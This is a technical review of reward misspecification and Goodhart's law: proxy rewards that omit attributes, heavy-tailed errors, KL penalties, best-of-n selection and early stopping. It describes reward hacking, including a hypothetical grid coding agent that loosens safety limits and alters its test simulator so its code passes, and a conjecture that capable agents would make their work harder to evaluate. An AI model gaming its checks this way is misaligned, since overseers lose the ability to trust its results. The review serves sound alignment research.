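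The condition is too strong because it excludes every utility with a lower bound. Suppose the designer's utility is xy instead of ln x + ln y. The ranking of states is unchanged, because ln x + ln y equals ln(xy), which strictly increases with xy. Utility still rises from 16 to 25 and then falls to 0.10. But xy is never below zero, so the set of feasible states with utility of at least zero contains every feasible state, including those where ln y is arbitrarily low. That set is unbounded and therefore not compact.

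Neth proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: in every state that is best for the designer, at least one omitted attribute is above its lowest value.
- Actual Balance: at the start, some omitted attribute is above its lowest value, and every possible state in which that attribute is at its lowest is worse than the start.

The agent drives omitted attributes to their lowest values. Given this result, Minimal Balance implies that maximising R doesn't maximise U, and Actual Balance implies that maximising R leaves the designer worse off than at the start. In the example, the outcome depends on how low y can go.

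| Lowest possible y | Utility at start | Utility at end | Compactness | Minimal Balance | Actual Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.77 | −2.30 | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| 3 | 2.77 | 3.04 | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| 6 | 2.77 | 3.18 | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| 0.01, with xy as the utility | 16 | 0.10 | Fails | Holds | Holds |

Compactness holds in all of the first three rows, but one outcome is a disaster, one is a modest gain, and one is the best possible. When y cannot fall below 6, the agent stops at (4, 6), which is also the best state for the designer. Actual Balance holds whenever y can fall below 2.

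The conditions also differ in how much they depend on the scale of U. Neth proves that positive affine transformations of U preserve compactness, but other monotonic transformations can destroy it, as the change to xy does. Actual Balance still holds after any strictly increasing transformation. Minimal Balance still holds after any transformation that keeps the same best states, even one that reorders all the others.

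Actual Balance is close to a restatement of its own conclusion, since it assumes that the world is worse than it is now whenever the omitted attribute is at its minimum. It is still useful as a test, because a designer who can't write down U may be able to judge whether any gain elsewhere would make up for losing an omitted attribute entirely. Neth points out that the results concern only the long run, so they don't predict how soon U falls. Actual Balance also allows U to fall from the first step.

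If measuring what the reward omits would let the designer optimise U itself, the regret is the most utility the designer should give up to measure it. If y can fall to 0.01, the regret is 3.22 + 2.30 = 5.52, so the designer should be willing to give up as much as 5.52 units of utility to measure y. If y can't fall below 3, the limit is only 0.17.

The same reasoning applies to a proxy that measures something the designer doesn't value. Suppose the designer cares only about x but rewards y, because the two have usually risen together. If x and y compete for resources, an agent that maximises y drives x to its minimum. Neth suggests that this explains why correlations disappear under optimisation pressure.

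### Revising the reward along the way

If the agent could hold every omitted attribute constant, raising R would never reduce any of them. In the logarithmic example, however, such an agent could do nothing, because x and y already use all 10 units. It could raise U only if some resources were idle. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also acknowledge that it is hard to make an agent protect a large and unknown set of attributes.

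Alternatively, the designer can change the reward at regular intervals. This fails if the agent might waste resources, because it could destroy a great deal of y for a tiny gain in x before the designer can react. The only safe choice in the worst case is then to switch the agent off immediately. If the agent never wastes resources, the designer can reward the attributes with the highest sensitivity. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that U then rises as long as the agent makes only small changes between revisions. In the example, the designer would reward x at first and stop the agent at (5, 5).

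In the model, combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. The designer rewards only the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, the agent holds the others constant, and they repeat this as the sensitivities change. For example, three attributes might share 12 units and start at 1, 2 and 9, with U as the sum of their logarithms.

| Step | Values | U |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 9 | 2.89 |
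| Trade the first against the third | 5, 2, 5 | 3.91 |
| Trade the first against the second | 3.5, 3.5, 5 | 4.11 |
| Trade the first against the third | 4.25, 3.5, 4.25 | 4.15 |

Further rounds approach 4, 4 and 4, where U is 4.16. At no point does the reward cover all three attributes.

Neth objects that this method requires the designer to measure every attribute and know its sensitivity, when designers usually use a proxy because they can't. The method is therefore more promising when attributes are hard to measure continuously than when nobody can measure them. Neth thinks a designer may at least have a general sense of whether things are getting better or worse, and could stop the agent when they get worse. But harm can take time to appear, and U may fall for reasons unrelated to the agent.

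### Paying people for several tasks

Economists studied omitted attributes as a question about pay. In the standard theory, pay is a compromise, because rewarding output motivates employees but also exposes them to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, note that this theory doesn't explain why so many employment contracts specify a fixed wage.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* can explain fixed wages even for employees who respond strongly to incentives and whose output the employer can measure well. Employees often divide their effort among several tasks, some of which are easier to measure than others, and paying for measured work draws effort away from the rest.

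Suppose a teacher has 10 hours, x for exam practice and y for everything else, and the school's utility U is again ln x + ln y. On a fixed salary, a teacher who doesn't mind how the hours are split has no reason to refuse the school's request for an equal split, which gives U = 3.22. Even a tiny bonus for exam practice makes each hour of it pay more than an hour of anything else. If the teacher cares only about pay and keeps 0.01 hours for everything else, U falls to −2.30.

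A fixed wage is harder to copy in reinforcement learning, because an agent that starts with random behaviour learns nothing from a constant reward. A language model that already behaves acceptably is more like a teacher on a fixed salary, because the designer can choose not to train it on a reward that leaves something out.

The damage depends on how the tasks affect each other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) summarises how this literature distinguishes substitutes from complements. Two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes further effort easier. Rewarding only one of two complements can therefore also increase effort on the other.

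Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes tasks that don't affect each other. If x and y had separate budgets of 10 units each, an agent starting at (2, 8) could raise x to 10 without changing y, and U would rise from 2.77 to 4.38. But R would give the agent no reason to avoid damaging y by accident.

### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. The agent divides a limited amount of effort among several dimensions of quality, with diminishing returns in each, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The weight the agent gives to a covered dimension is

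λ × (evaluation's weight) + (1 − λ) × (designer's weight),

where λ is between 0 and 1 and measures how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. For an omitted dimension, only the second term remains. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more effort into an omitted dimension than is best for the designer, and usually puts in less. They conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium that no engineering fix can remove.

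Applying these weights to the logarithmic example shows how weak this result is. If the designer's and the evaluation's weights are all 1, the agent gives x a weight of 1 and y a weight of 1 − λ, and divides the 10 units in proportion to those weights. With λ = 0.5, y gets 3.3 units and U is 3.10, above its starting value of 2.77. U falls below the starting value only if λ is above 0.75; with λ = 0.9, for example, it is 2.11. The theorem therefore shows that U falls short of its best possible value, but not that the agent lowers U from where it started, so calling every such shortfall reward hacking stretches the term.

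Even a shortfall isn't inevitable under the basic assumptions. Suppose there are 10 units of effort, quality in each dimension is ln(1 + effort), and the designer's weights are 20 for a covered dimension and 1 for an omitted one. The last unit of effort on the covered dimension adds about 20/11, or 1.8, while the first on the omitted dimension adds at most 1. The designer would therefore want all 10 units spent on the covered dimension, and the agent spends them that way. Wang and Huang's proof doesn't account for this case. Assuming that the first bit of effort in each dimension is infinitely productive would exclude it, but they treat that assumption as optional. Neth's Minimal Balance serves the same purpose.

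Wang and Huang also propose a "distortion index" that engineers could calculate before deployment. The index is the agent's weight on a dimension divided by the designer's. They predict too much effort on any covered dimension with an index above 1, but the effort a dimension gets depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions. Suppose the designer gives three dimensions a weight of 1 each, quality is the square root of effort, and λ is 0.5. The evaluation gives the first dimension a weight of 10, the second 1.1 and the third none. The second then has an index of 1.05, but the agent gives it only about 3.5% of its effort instead of a third, because nearly all the effort goes to the first.

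Their other main result concerns agents that use tools. If every pair of tools can interact in a way that affects quality, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools at least 5,050. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool would cover at most 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100. This is a good reason to test how tools work together, but the number of dimensions doesn't measure how much utility depends on each one. Some omitted dimensions may also improve along with the covered ones. Wang and Huang mention, for example, that reasoning effort can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

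A designer might avoid counting dimensions by scoring the whole task with one number. The important question is then whether that score depends on everything the designer cares about. Wang and Huang object that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator is. Their objection fails because the designer's utility in their model is also a single number, and an agent trained on exactly that number would have no distortion. Wang and Huang also conjecture, without a complete proof, that sufficiently capable agents would spend effort making their work harder to evaluate.

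### How much information a safe reward needs

A designer could try to solve the problem by specifying more of what matters. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy estimate how much information this would take. They consider rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on the actions that lead to them. The designer has to set the reward before the agent learns how the world works.

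This definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the highest average utility of any policy chosen without information about the world or the designer's preferences. For example, a robot with random control settings falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is the highest average utility from a fully capable agent that maximises a reward containing no such information. This agent may rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal, so the primordial value is usually much lower. A catastrophe is average utility below a safety threshold set between the two values. The threshold can be as high as the contemporary value, so a catastrophe in this sense could be fairly mild.

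Marklund and colleagues illustrate a serious failure with a coding agent that manages software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. Engineers could correct either problem once they knew about it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out in advance.

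Their theorem states that a reward which avoids catastrophe must carry at least this much information about the designer's utility:

D/a.

Here a is the attainability of outcomes. Each outcome has an average probability, across the possible environments, that a fully capable agent could bring it about, and a is the highest of these averages. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins. The first comes up heads with probability equal to the safety threshold, and the second with probability equal to the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of utility at that baseline.

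In the paper's toy case, each outcome is either safe, with a utility of 1, or unsafe, with a utility of 0. Most policies may lead to safe outcomes even though few outcomes are safe, so random behaviour does little harm. The standard deviation drops out of the formula. Suppose 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe, 1 in 1,000 is attainable, and the threshold is 0.5. This is like sorting the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest reward in that group. The designer doesn't know which group it will be, so the reward has to rank a safe outcome first in about half of them. This takes about 4 bits per group, or about 4,000 bits in total.

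That is only 500 bytes. Even if only one outcome in a million were attainable, the total would be half a megabyte, much less than the data that developers already use to train reward models. Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount is prohibitive by supposing that specifying one outcome takes terabytes and that the designer may need millions or billions of alternatives. But the bound counts only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, not to describe it in full. If 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe, about 10 bits are enough to pick one from a shared list, however long the outcome's description is. Terabytes would be necessary only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

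The theorem also assumes that the utilities of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, even one that differs by a single pixel. Real preferences are more regular. In the logarithmic example, one short formula gives the utility of every state.

Marklund and colleagues partly relax the assumption by sorting outcomes into known clusters, with utility the same throughout each cluster but independent between clusters. The same bound applies, except that a is now the attainability of a cluster, so how much information clustering saves depends on how attainability varies within a cluster. Suppose each cluster contains 1,000 outcomes and each outcome independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable. A given cluster then has about a 63% chance of containing at least one attainable outcome, and the bound in the toy case drops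 from 4,000 bits to about 6. If all the outcomes in a cluster are attainable or none are, the bound stays at 4,000. Marklund and colleagues think the all-or-none case is closer to reality, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. They leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that, however small the permitted misspecification, some proxy within that limit is catastrophic. The theorem shows only that such a proxy exists, whereas the information bound applies to every reward that carries too little information. The paper describes the proxy constructed in the proof as not particularly natural, and predicts that most natural proxies will be well aligned if they meet a strict enough standard.

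A reward with very little information can still be useful if optimisation pressure is low. Marklund and colleagues call this "Goldilocks' Law". They start with a random choice among the best uninformed policies and gradually shift probability towards those with a higher proxy reward R. They prove that, for any information limit above zero, some reward within the limit and some level of pressure together raise average utility above the contemporary value, provided the starting policies sometimes differ in how well they actually do.

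In the proof, R is a small multiple η of the true utility plus random noise. As pressure rises from zero, average utility initially grows at η times the variance in utility among the starting policies. Suppose there are two such policies, worth 1 and 0, and the designer can't tell in advance which is which. With η = 0.01 and normally distributed noise with a variance of 1, the reward carries less than a ten-thousandth of a bit of information about which policy is better, and average utility initially rises by 0.0025 per unit of pressure. The theorem guarantees some gain, but the gain may be tiny, and the designer still has to find the point at which more pressure begins to do harm.

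## How strong selection favours the reward's errors

The options with the highest scores tend to be the ones the reward overrates most, so random errors don't cancel out when someone selects for high reward. If the proxy reward is R = U + error, where U is the designer's utility, the expected U at very high R depends on how common large errors are and whether they tend to occur where U is low.

### Normal errors

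Suppose U and the error are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. Let a be the variance of U and b the variance of the error. To find the expected U at a given R, look for the number k that makes the remainder U − kR uncorrelated with R. The covariance of U and R is a, and the variance of R is a + b, so k = a/(a + b). When normal variables like these are uncorrelated, they are also independent, so the remainder averages zero at every level of R. Therefore

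expected U at a given R = a/(a + b) × R.

This is regressional Goodhart. If a is 1 and b is 4, an option that scores 10 is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 20 is worth 4. The average gap between score and worth grows from 8 to 16, but the higher-scoring option is still better for the designer.

If both variances are 1 and the designer picks the option with the highest R, the average U of that option rises slowly with the number of options, from 1.09 with 10 to 1.77 with 100 and 2.29 with 1,000.

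*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the result to normal errors that are correlated with U. If their covariance with U is c, the fraction becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that U varies more than the error, in which case selection still raises U. Without that assumption, the fraction can be negative. With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, it is −1/6, so an option that scores 12 has an expected U of −2. When the fraction is negative, R and U are negatively correlated across all options, so a designer could detect the problem before selecting anything.

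### Light and heavy tails

If errors are normally distributed, very large ones are extremely rare. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. In a power law, for example, doubling x divides that probability by a roughly constant factor.

Suppose half of all options are good, with U = 1, and half are bad, with U = 0. An option that scores 10 has an error of 9 if it is good and 10 if it is bad. Its expected U is the probability that it is good. The table compares three error distributions: normal with a standard deviation of 1, Laplace with a scale of 1 (its tails fall exponentially), and Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom (its tails follow a power law).

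| R | Expected U, normal error | Expected U, Laplace error | Expected U, Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

Under a normal distribution, an error of 10 is about 13,000 times less likely than an error of 9, so an option that scores 10 is almost certainly good. Under the Laplace distribution, each extra point makes an error about 2.7 times less likely, so raising the score above 1 gives no further information about U. Under Student's t, an error of 10 is only 1.5 times less likely than an error of 9, and an error of 100 is almost as likely as one of 99, so a score of 100 gives almost no information about U.

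Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Whether or Where?* that this pattern holds generally when U is bounded and the error is independent of U. As R increases, expected U approaches its maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and returns to its average over all options with heavy-tailed errors.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had already linked Goodhart's law to the tails of the error. They examine the correlation between the designer's utility U and the proxy reward R among the options with the highest R. The law is weak if this correlation falls to about zero, which makes further selection useless, and strong if it becomes negative, which makes further selection harmful.

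| Designer's utility | Independent error | Effect of selecting ever more strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Correlation slowly approaches zero, but U keeps rising |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | U rises, then stays level |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law | U rises, then falls back to its average |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Correlation approaches 1 |
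| Power law | Power law with a much heavier tail | Correlation becomes negative |

The first row shows that correlation can be misleading. The correlation fades because the remaining options all have similar scores, so R can't separate them well, but selection is still useful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang count this case as a very weak Goodhart's law, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call it "benign".

In the second row, if the average error is 0.1, average U rises from 0.5 to 0.90 by the time the designer keeps only the top tenth of options, and stays there under stricter selection. In the last two rows, the highest scores mostly reflect whichever has the heavier tail, U (real successes) or the error. The harm may start only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the strong form appeared only when they selected about the top one in four million.

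Even in the harmful cases, when errors are independent like these, U only loses its earlier gains from selection, falling back towards the average of all options but not below it.

A high overall correlation between R and U doesn't rule out such a decline. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, as a rule of thumb, selecting no smaller a fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is that correlation, so even if ρ is 0.99, the designer should keep at least the top 14%. This rule can be too cautious. If U is uniform and the density of the error falls as 1/x⁵, the designer can select down to about the top 4% at the same correlation before average U starts to fall. If the errors are normal instead, average U doesn't start to fall, however small the selected fraction.

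The type of tail also doesn't determine when U starts to decline. Gui and colleagues simulated choosing the highest-scoring of up to 512 options. When the errors followed a Student's t distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, U peaked and then fell. With 30 degrees of freedom, U was still rising at 512 options, although in theory it must eventually return to the average. A curve that is still rising therefore doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed.

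### When errors depend on utility

The results are worse if the reward is less reliable for bad options. Suppose again that half of all options are good and half are bad, and that errors are normal with an average of zero, but now with a standard deviation of 1 for good options and 2 for bad ones. Expected U falls from 0.69 at a score of 1 to 0.45 at 3 and 0.02 at 5, far below the average of 0.5 across all options. Most of the highest scores come from bad options, because their errors vary more.

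Gui and colleagues proved that when errors are normal but their variance differs across levels of U, extreme scores come mostly from the level with the largest variance. In one of their simulated cases, selection lowered U even though the proxy's rank accuracy was about 83%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a more extreme example, in which the error has zero mean and the same variance at every level of U, but a heavier tail at lower levels. Expected U then falls without limit as selection strengthens.

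Errors with lighter tails can do more harm when the errors depend on U. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case in which large errors tend to occur where U is close to zero, its minimum. Doubling a high threshold for R cuts expected U to about a quarter if the density of the error falls as 1/x³, but to about a sixteenth if it falls as 1/x⁵, which is a lighter tail.

Algorithms that influence their users can produce this kind of dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has already shown, an effect the proxy underestimated. Across 100,000 randomly generated algorithms, the proxy's correlation with the true goal was 0.8. The best algorithm scored about 56,500 on the true goal, but the one that ranked highest on the proxy scored only 986 on the true goal.

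### Best-of-n selection

A simple formula gives the KL divergence of best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n independent outputs. Let u be the winner's percentile among the model's ordinary outputs, as a number between 0 and 1. Any of the n outputs can win, and the other n − 1 must then score lower, so the density of u is n × uⁿ⁻¹. This density is also the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The KL divergence from the original model is the average of its logarithm:

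log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u).

For the winner, the average of log u is −1/n, so the KL divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.40 for n = 10 and 3.62 for n = 100. OpenAI notes that reaching a KL divergence of 10 takes about 60,000 samples. Its reinforcement learning could typically reach roughly that level before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n selection is therefore practical only for fairly low optimisation pressure.

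The formula is exact only if no single output has a positive probability. Otherwise it is an upper bound, according to *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024).

The three-output example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* shows the difference. The outputs are worth 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The third has the highest proxy score but a usual probability of only 0.02, so it loses with probability 0.98ⁿ. The second wins only if every sample is the second output, which has probability 0.49ⁿ. The first wins in all other cases. Expected utility is therefore

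0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

| n | First wins | Second wins | Third wins | Expected U | Actual KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 | 0 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 82% | 0.1% | 18% | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 0.47 | 3.10 |

This decline occurs because the errors depend on utility, with the worst output having the largest error. Heavy tails play no part, since the errors are only −0.28, −0.12 and 0.24.

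Because the third output is rare, it does little harm until selection is strong. Gui and colleagues proved that a flaw confined to the top-scoring fraction δ of outputs has little effect on best-of-n selection until n approaches 1/δ. Here δ is 0.02, so 1/δ is 50. A designer who tested only n = 4 would see a clear improvement and no sign of the harm.

Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so the third output, which beats the first by 0.02, would win equally often with a lead of 0.0001. With a KL penalty, the result of training also depends on the size of the lead. If β is the weight of the penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each output's usual probability by exp(R/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the example, expected U is 0.86 at β = 0.05 and 0.55 at β = 0.005. If the third output led by only 0.0001, expected U would still be 0.88 at β = 0.005.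 As β approaches zero, however, the probability of choosing the third output approaches 1, however small its lead.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

The same formula shows when a KL penalty works well. Because R = U + error,

exp(R/β) = exp(U/β) × exp(error/β).

If the error is independent of U and the second factor has a finite average, that factor doesn't change the policy's distribution over U, so the policy raises U exactly as much as if R had no error. For example, if U and the error are both normal with variance 1, setting β to 0.5 raises the average U from 0 to 2 and the average R from 0 to 4. The KL divergence is 4, twice what the same rise in U would require without the error.

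Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied whether such a penalty protects the designer in general. Their favourable result is that U grows without limit as β approaches zero if U and the error are independent and light-tailed and U has no upper limit.

If the error is heavy-tailed, exp(error/β) has an infinite average for every β, so there is no best policy. Kwa and colleagues show how to construct policies with very high R and almost no KL divergence. They choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of outputs with R above t to c/t, where c is a constant. They multiply the probability of each of these outputs by the same factor and scale down the other probabilities so that the total is still 1.

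Suppose the probability that the original model's output has R above t is 1/t³, for every t ≥ 1. The model's average R is then 1.5. The table shows the results for c = 10.

| Threshold t | Original probability above t | New probability above t | New average R | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 16.5 | 0.15 |
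| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 16.5 | 0.002 |

As the threshold t rises, outputs above it become less common but more extreme, so average R stays high. The KL divergence is roughly the new probability above t multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which that probability has increased. The new probability falls as 1/t, while the logarithm grows much more slowly than t, so the KL divergence approaches zero. If the original probability above t were e⁻ᵗ instead, the logarithm would grow about as fast as t, and the KL divergence would approach 10. With a normal distribution, the KL divergence would keep growing.

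Raising c can make the average R as high as the designer likes, and a high enough threshold then makes the KL divergence as small as desired, but the average U barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that if U is light-tailed under the original model, a policy with a very small KL divergence can't have a much higher average U. In the last row, R has risen from 1.5 to 16.5, but 9,999 outputs in 10,000 are still ordinary.

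The construction applies to language models on the assumption that each chosen token (a word or part of a word) is simply added to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. It gives a probability for every finished text, and these probabilities determine the probability of each next token. The construction doesn't require the error to be independent of U.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that R and the KL divergence both keep growing, which would allow U to grow as well. They are more worried about developers who keep adjusting β to hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. U can then rise only to a limited level, but a policy can still increase R by making rare errors more extreme. Kwa and colleagues argue that the policy would give up some ordinary quality to do this, and that U would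 probably end up near its starting value. They base this on a simple model with three adjustable quantities (quality, frequency of reward hacking and severity of reward hacking) and offer no proof.

### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models in 2024. They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and gave the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, another 16,000 texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

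Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but Llama was extraordinarily unlikely to produce it. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 in reward, with a KL divergence of about 13, whereas the construction requires a large gain in reward with a small KL divergence.

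These tests are reassuring but limited. They measured the tail of R, and Kwa and colleagues take a light-tailed R as a strong sign, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed too. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model's accuracy on the original outputs may not carry over to the trained model's outputs.

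If the errors in these reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain why U has often fallen under strong optimisation in experiments with language models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on U, which would violate the independence assumption in their favourable result. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

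In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) name reward-model scores as one place where heavy tails arise, and show that training with a KL constraint can end in catastrophic Goodhart if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed. Their experiments used rewards deliberately made heavy-tailed, as well as attacks on the reward through the choice of tokens.

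Gui and colleagues looked for harmful errors directly, using answers that a benchmark had marked as correct or incorrect. They examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. In six combinations, all on a coding task, the top eighth of answers by score contained a smaller share of correct answers than average. With one reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n selection peaked at n = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at n = 32. With three others, best-of-n selection was worse from the start than choosing at random, and accuracy fell by 7.6 to 17.1 points.

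The shape of the scores alone did not show which combinations were at risk. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) treats the tail of the proxy scores as a critical factor in reward hacking during selection. Gui and colleagues did not test that method, but a simple measure of the spread of the top scores identified the at-risk combinations less reliably than chance. The proportion of answer pairs that the reward model ranked correctly was a much better predictor, about as good as the number of top-scoring answers that were correct.

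## Choosing how far to let the agent optimise

A designer who can't remove the errors from a proxy reward R can still limit how far the agent optimises it. Under "Goldilocks' Law", some moderate amount of optimisation helps, but the designer can't find that amount by watching the true utility U and stopping at its peak. Every method for choosing the amount relies on an assumption, either about how far R is from U or about which behaviour is already safe.

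### Why utility falls when training turns a corner

Karwowski and colleagues explain the fall in U geometrically. The possible visit counts form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, and each reward is a direction in that space. Moving the visit counts in that direction raises the return fastest, and moving them at right angles to it leaves the return unchanged.

Suppose an agent faces two situations equally often, whatever it does, and has two actions in each. Let x and y be the probabilities that it takes the first action in the first and second situations, respectively, so every policy is a point in the unit square. Let the designer's utility be U = x − 0.3y and the proxy reward be R = x + 0.5y. Raising y therefore increases R but lowers U. Training by steepest ascent always moves in the available direction that raises R fastest. From (0.2, 0.2), it adds half as much to y as to x until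 it reaches the edge of the square.

| Policy (x, y) | R | U |
|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2), the start | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| (1, 0.6), at the edge | 1.30 | 0.82 |
| (1, 0.8) | 1.40 | 0.76 |
| (1, 1), the end | 1.50 | 0.70 |

Inside the square, the gain in U from x outweighs the loss from y. At the edge, x can't rise any further, so the agent can increase R only by increasing y, which lowers U. U starts to fall because the direction of training changes, while both rewards remain the same linear functions.

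In a larger polytope, the training path meets one face after another and turns each time. Karwowski and colleagues prove that under steepest ascent, the gain in R per unit of distance never increases from one stretch to the next. The path therefore points further away from R as training continues, and the risk that it also points away from U grows.

### The angle between two rewards

Whether U falls depends on the angle between U and R. Before measuring it, Karwowski and colleagues remove the part of each reward that can't affect the ranking of policies, such as potential-based shaping. An angle of 0 degrees then means that the two rewards rank all policies alike, and 180 degrees means that they rank them in opposite orders. In the square, the cosine of the angle is

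(1 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5)/(√1.09 × √1.25) = 0.73,

so the angle is about 43 degrees. In the miniature boat race it is about 80 degrees, even though the two rewards differ only in the lagoon.

If the angle between U and R is below 90 degrees, U rises as long as training moves straight along R. Once training meets a face, U can fall only if the angle between U and R is larger than the angle between R and the perpendicular to that face. At the right-hand edge of the square, R is about 27 degrees from the perpendicular, so U can fall there only if it is more than about 27 degrees from R. Even then, U may not fall, because it could lie on the other side of R. For example, U = 0.3x + y is 47 degrees from R but rises all the way up the edge.

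### A rule for stopping early

A designer who doesn't know U but knows that it lies within an angle θ of R can check whether a step is safe. Karwowski and colleagues prove that some utility within θ of R ranks policy A above policy B if and only if

[R(B) − R(A)]/distance between A and B < sin θ × length of R,

where the distance is between the two policies' visit counts. The left side is the gain in R per unit of distance on the way from A to B. It equals the length of R times the cosine of the angle between the step and R. If that angle plus θ exceeds 90 degrees, some permitted utility points backwards along the step, and the step would lower it.

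The early-stopping rule stops training before the first step that satisfies this inequality. In the square, R has length 1.118, so with the true angle of 43 degrees the threshold is about 0.77. R rises by 1.118 per unit of distance across the interior, but by only 0.5 up the edge. The rule therefore stops training at (1, 0.6), where U is 0.82. If the gain per unit of distance never increases during training, the stopping point is the best policy on the path for the least favourable utility within the angle.

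Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in four kinds of small environment: grids, grids with a cliff beside the route, trees, and environments with random transitions and up to 512 states. In each, they drew two random rewards, used one as U, and blended it with the other to create proxies increasingly far from U. This produced 30,400 data points. U rose and then fell in 19.3% of them, and the fall tended to be larger when the proxy was further from U. The number of states made no significant difference.

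With early stopping, U never fell during training. But the rule also stopped some runs in which U would have kept rising, and the average loss of true reward from stopping ranged from about 10% in the random environments to 44% in the cliff grids. The median loss in the random environments was only about 0.1%, but some runs in every kind of environment lost almost all their true reward. In other runs, stopping increased the final utility by as much as 62%. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall in U matters more than good performance.

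The 19.3% figure is for randomly generated rewards, so it doesn't estimate how often carefully designed ones fail. How high U rises before it falls also depends on the path training takes. From (0.5, 0.5) in the square, steepest ascent takes U to 0.78 before it falls to 0.70. Gradually removing a bonus for random behaviour takes the policy to the same corner along a curve on which U peaks at 0.72. A commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' summary of their paper argued that reinforcement learning for language models is probably very unlike steepest ascent through visit counts, so the results may not carry over.

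### Where the bound on the angle comes from

The rule can fail if the bound is too small. If the designer believes that the angle in the square is at most 20 degrees, training continues to (1, 1), as it would without a rule. A bound that is too large is safe but can stop training too early. If U is actually x + 0.1y, which is 21 degrees from R, a bound of 43 degrees still stops training at (1, 0.6), where U is 1.06 instead of the 1.10 it would reach at (1, 1).

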